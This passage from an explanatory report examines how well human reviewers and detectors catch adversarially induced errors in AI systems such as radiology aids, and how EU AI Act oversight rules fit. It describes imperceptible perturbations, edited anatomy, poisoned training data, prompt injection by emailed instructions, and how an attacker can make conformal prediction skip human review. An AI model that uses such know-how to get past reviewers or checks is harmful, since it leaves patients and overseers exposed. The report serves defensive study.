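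The share of errors a reviewer catches can also change when the AI changes. In an invented example, a hospital faces 100 attacks on its scans. Half add noise too faint to see, and the radiologist catches 90% of the resulting errors because the scan still shows the right diagnosis. The other half edit the anatomy, and the radiologist catches only 30% of those errors. The hospital then installs an improved AI that resists most of the noise but not the edits, so the radiologist catches a smaller share of the remaining errors.

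| Type of attack | Attacks | Fooled the AI | Caught by the radiologist | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, old AI | 50 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Edited anatomy, old AI | 50 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Faint noise, improved AI | 50 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Edited anatomy, improved AI | 50 | 40 | 12 | 28 |

The number of attacks that fool the AI drops from 80 to 50, but the number that cause harm only drops from 32 to 29, because the radiologist was already catching most of the errors from noise. The radiologist now catches 42% of the AI's errors overall, down from 60%, despite being no worse at catching either type. A hospital that still assumed 60% would expect 20 harmful errors instead of 29.

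### False alarms and the time they take

The best of the five specialists in the mammogram study had a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 6%. Suppose this person examines 10,000 images, one of which someone has altered. They will flag about 600 sound images and have a 71% chance of flagging the altered one. On average, about 0.12% of the flags are correct:

0.71 / (0.71 + 600) ≈ 0.0012

If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, the hospital spends 100 hours for a 71% chance of finding one altered image. The specialist could flag fewer images by requiring stronger evidence. If they lowered their false alarm rate to 0.1% with the same d′ of 2.1, they would flag only about ten unaltered images, but their chance of catching the altered one would fall to about 16%.

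A reviewer who looks only for signs of tampering gains little from the time spent on 600 false alarms. Checking whether the AI's answers are right seems a better use of time, because some of the flags will turn out to be ordinary errors that the hospital benefits from correcting anyway.

A quick way to settle each case would also help. For example, software could compare each flagged image with a protected copy stored when the scanner produced it, which takes seconds. But a hospital that can do this for 600 images can do it for all 10,000, and then it doesn't need a person to choose which ones to check.

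### What happens after a catch

Suppose again that a reviewer catches 90% of an attacker's attempts, each independently of the others. Over ten attempts, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success if nobody reports the catches, but a 10% chance if the first catch ends the campaign.

Most organisations are somewhere in between, because some catches lead to an investigation and others end up as a corrected file and nothing more. If r is the chance that a catch ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

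P(success) = 0.1 × (1 − q¹⁰) / (1 − q), where q = 0.9 × (1 − r)

Here q is the chance that the reviewer catches an attempt but the attacker can still try again.

| Chance that a catch ends the campaign | Attacker's chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even if only one catch in five ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of success falls by almost half. Raising the reviewer's hit rate from 90% to 95% without any reporting would lower that chance only to 40%. An organisation facing repeated attacks may therefore gain more from a good way to report suspicious errors than from a better reviewer. The benefit is smaller if it takes weeks to shut the attacker out, as it did in Maroochy.

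A reviewer who sees one strange error usually can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose separate layers of oversight for a similar reason. In their framework, a radiologist corrects individual reports, while other staff look for problems across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The researchers also recommend clear ways to pass concerns between layers.

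Reporting every error would overwhelm the people who receive the reports. If the AI makes ordinary errors on 3% of 10,000 scans, they would get up to 300 reports, perhaps none of them about an attack. Reviewers could instead report only the most suspicious errors, such as a confident wrong answer on an easy case, or the same odd error appearing several times in one week. An attacker who knew this rule could try to avoid triggering it, although that would also limit what they could do.

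### Changing how people review

Reviewers who judge each case before seeing the AI's answer can compare that answer with their own, and they have to search scans that the AI would have cleared. But in the aircraft experiments, everyone answered first, and some people still switched to the AI's wrong answer. No group saw the AI's answer at the start, so these experiments can't show how much judging first helped.

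The main drawback of having radiologists judge scans before seeing the AI's output is the extra time. If a radiologist needs five minutes to read a scan alone and three with the AI's help, judging first adds two minutes per scan, or about 67 hours over 2,000 scans. Asking for an independent judgement on only a random tenth of the scans would take less time. This would directly protect only those scans, but it would show how often the radiologist and the AI disagree when neither has influenced the other. If they disagree much more often on these scans than in normal work, the radiologist is probably following the AI too readily.

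Independent evidence can help reviewers a lot or only a little. Seeing the original image nearly doubled the sensitivity (d′) of the students Liu and colleagues tested, but a trustworthy second photo raised identity professionals' accuracy at spotting morphs by only about five percentage points. The benefit is smaller when reviewers have to judge which differences between the images matter, as the professionals did.

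People also have to take in what the second source shows, which some students in Manzey and colleagues' study failed to do. Even sources that no one has tampered with sometimes disagree. If two scans of the same patient lead to different answers 2% of the time without any tampering, a hospital that repeats 10,000 scans will have about 200 disagreements to resolve. A second CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation, so a hospital would probably reserve it for serious decisions.

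Telling reviewers that an AI system makes mistakes takes little effort and can lead them to check its recommendations more thoroughly. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others read about their responsibility for the decision. Those who had learned about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read about their responsibility did not. Organisations that make someone formally responsible for an AI system therefore may not be able to rely on that responsibility to make the person careful.

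People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so we can't conclude that the information about errors improved anyone's choices. Instructions also have limits, since many students in Manzey and colleagues' study followed a wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning to check. False warnings about a specific attack can do harm, as they seem to have done for some of the pilots approaching Munich.

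Practice at finding the AI's faults sounds more promising than a warning. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested such practice with 234 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first judged each review without the AI, then saw its advice with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and made a final decision. Some also had a practice session with eight reviews, in which they corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right and immediately learned the answer.

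After the practice, people relied on the AI less, but they were no better at knowing when to rely on it. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it, and that overconfidence in their own ability may have made this worse. The AI's advice was also wrong in half of the practice reviews, which may have made it look less reliable than it was.

Seeing the aid give one wrong diagnosis worked better for Manzey and colleagues' students, who were then much less likely to follow another. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Students who doubted a diagnosis could check the nitrogen flow, while people who doubted the AI's assessment of a hotel review had only their own impression of the text. Practice seems to make people more doubtful in both cases, but doubt helps only if they can find the right answer. Training doesn't reliably teach people to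 spot tampering, since it clearly helped only one of the five mammogram specialists.

### Software that looks for tampering

Automated detectors can find changes that are too small for people to see. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) attacked AI models that looked for cancer in three kinds of image, then tested whether other models could tell the altered images from unaltered ones. They used a perturbation budget of 0.004 (about 1/255), a size that people almost always missed in Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs.

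| Type of image | Cancer model's accuracy on unaltered images | Cancer model's accuracy on altered images | Accuracy of one of the two best detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 100% |
| Mammogram | 76.4% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 7.7% | 90.0% |

This is far better than people do with such small changes, but another detector achieved only 67.1% on mammograms. All the detectors were less reliable with even smaller perturbations, although those also caused fewer errors in the cancer models. Joel and colleagues trained the detectors on altered images from one attack and tested them on that attack and two closely related ones, so the results may not apply to other types of attack. For example, a detector trained on faint noise may miss a realistic false tumour.

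A detector that scores 100% on a test may still raise a troublesome number of false alarms. The mammogram test had at most about 565 unaltered images, and a detector that makes no mistakes on that many could still have a false alarm rate of around 0.5%, or 50 false alarms in every 10,000 unaltered images. That is far fewer than the specialist's 600, but if attacks were rare, nearly all of the detector's flags would still be wrong.

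Combining two defences can work less well than using one alone. Joel and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the cancer models. On a set of MRI images, half of them altered, the MRI model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 74.1% with a detector, 87.9% with adversarial training and 80.0% with both. The combination did worse than adversarial training alone, probably in part because the detector also rejected some unaltered images.

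A human reviewer adds most to a detector when the two miss different attacks. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers stopped six of the commands that the automated check missed, but would have stopped about 16 at their overall rejection rate. People and software therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous. The result might differ for medical images, where software can detect invisible noise and a radiologist can see that the diagnosis is wrong.

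Digital signatures can reveal tampering however the image looks, so they can expose a false tumour that would convince any radiologist. The scanner calculates a short code from the image file and a secret key, and the hospital's software later checks that the file still matches the code. Changing one pixel breaks the match. Harmless changes such as compression also break it, so the hospital has to sign the file again after each approved change or accept false alarms.

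A signature protects a file only after someone has signed it. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the scanner or has poisoned the AI's training data. Someone who submits a morphed passport photo, or emails hidden instructions to an AI assistant, has sent an authentic file. In those cases, the organisation still needs to judge the content or limit what the AI can do with it.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

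An organisation can find out how many bad cases reviewers catch by running seeded tests, in which it slips known bad cases into their normal work. Airports already do this in baggage screening with threat image projection software, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag and learns straight away whether it was a test.

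Airports use these decisions to measure screeners' detection rates, as *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains. The tests can also improve performance, because screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely get. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time over concerns that their accuracy will drop, and test results can help show whether that limit makes sense.

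A hospital could test its radiologists in the same way, by occasionally showing them an old scan with a wrong AI answer and telling them it was a test before anyone acts on the answer. Unlike most laboratory experiments, this would measure what people catch when they are busy and don't know which case is the test. The hospital could count false alarms from the radiologists' other cases. It would need a reliable way to keep the planted scans out of real patients' records.

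A few tests give only a rough estimate of one person's hit rate. A radiologist who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an estimated hit rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 out of 200, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and one in 100 is a test, collecting 200 results takes 400 working days, and the hospital may well have replaced the AI by then. For baggage screening, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends combining enough data before judging a screener. A hospital that pooled the results of ten radiologists would have 200 in 40 days, but they would measure only the group's overall hit rate.

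The same paper also recommends a large library of test images that represent the items screeners need to find. Such a library is harder to build for attacks on AI, because guns change slowly, while an attacker can choose a method that isn't in the library. Suppose a third of a hospital's tests use obvious edits, a third use visible noise and a third use realistic false tumours, and reviewers catch 95%, 90% and 40% of them. The average hit rate is 75%, but an attacker who knows what works will use false tumours, and reviewers would catch only 40% of those. If the library contained no false tumours, the hospital would measure a hit rate above 90%.

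Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. Some projected baggage images contain visible flaws or implausible combinations of objects, and a screener who spots these may do well on tests without getting better at finding real guns. New test cases would reduce this problem, preferably made by people who haven't seen the old cases and are trying to get past the reviewers. A hospital also has to decide whether success means only correcting an error or also reporting it, because a radiologist who corrects every planted error but never tells anyone would have a perfect hit rate and do nothing to stop an attacker from trying again.

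### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including software that scores exams, sorts CVs, helps decide who gets a loan or forms part of the safety equipment in transport. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the high-risk rules also cover AI-enabled medical devices, which would include many tools like the radiologist's decision aid.

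Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also supply the system in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias.

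A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If each accepts 30% of wrong identifications and their errors are independent, 9% get past both. The benefit is much smaller if the same misleading image fools both. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

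Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals with attackers, whereas Article 14 doesn't mention them. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause errors. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but its wording is probably broad enough to include it.

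Article 15 requires technical solutions, so a provider probably can't comply just by saying that a person will notice attacks. Providers must state the AI's accuracy in its instructions for use, but neither article requires anyone to measure how often the overseer catches errors, whether ordinary or induced. A hospital could therefore receive an accuracy figure for the software but not for radiologists using it.

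Neither article applies to these systems yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers who follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared.

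The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendments left the Act's core obligations alone but weakened a general duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations now only have to support the development of staff's knowledge, whereas before they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that it was sufficient. They can still train their reviewers properly, but the general duty gives them less reason to.

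### Whether oversight laws expect too much of people

The best-known criticism of such laws comes from Green, who in 2022 reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security. A government agency can then justify using a faulty system because a person is overseeing it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green wanted institutions to take responsibility instead, and to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them.

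Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* the irony that organisations often introduce AI because they hope it will make better decisions than people do, then ask the same people to correct it. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how it worked. The researchers want the Act to require tests of human oversight.

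In reply, Sterz and colleagues argue that the evidence is mixed, because human operators have caught automated systems' errors in several studies. They think that oversight can work if the overseer meets four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation and what they could do about it
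- self-control, including the ability to stay attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that they actually want to prevent the harm

An attacker can undermine a reviewer's epistemic access and leave the other conditions for effective oversight intact. A radiologist looking at an edited scan may have the authority to overrule the AI, be alert and care about the patient, but still not know that anything is wrong, and so see no reason to overrule it.

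Better design can also improve results without making people more vigilant. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the AI offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the AI decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has made decisions more accurate on some tasks. But the 95% guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to set up the method. An attacker can break that assumption and produce a set whose only answer is wrong, so no person would review it.

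Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight in a more limited role, as one layer among several. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and acknowledge that it may be impossible in some situations. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which is close to Green's criticism. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on what providers must do and pays too little attention to design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a hospital that gives its radiologists too little time can undo much of what a provider has done to keep them alert.

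Green's critics are right that people can catch errors under good conditions, but this doesn't justify assuming that they will in any particular workplace. The benefit of review also depends on what the organisation would do without it. A reviewer who catches 20% of induced errors makes the system safer if nothing else changes. But if the organisation trusts the reviewer and therefore uses an AI that is fooled twice as often, the chance of harm rises by 60%, since 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

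Requiring evidence of a reviewer's performance before relying on their checks would make that mistake easier to notice. For ordinary errors, seeded tests could supply much of this evidence, because an organisation can collect real examples from its own AI. For attacks, a regulator would also have to decide which ones to test and how soon reviewers should be tested again after a new method appears.
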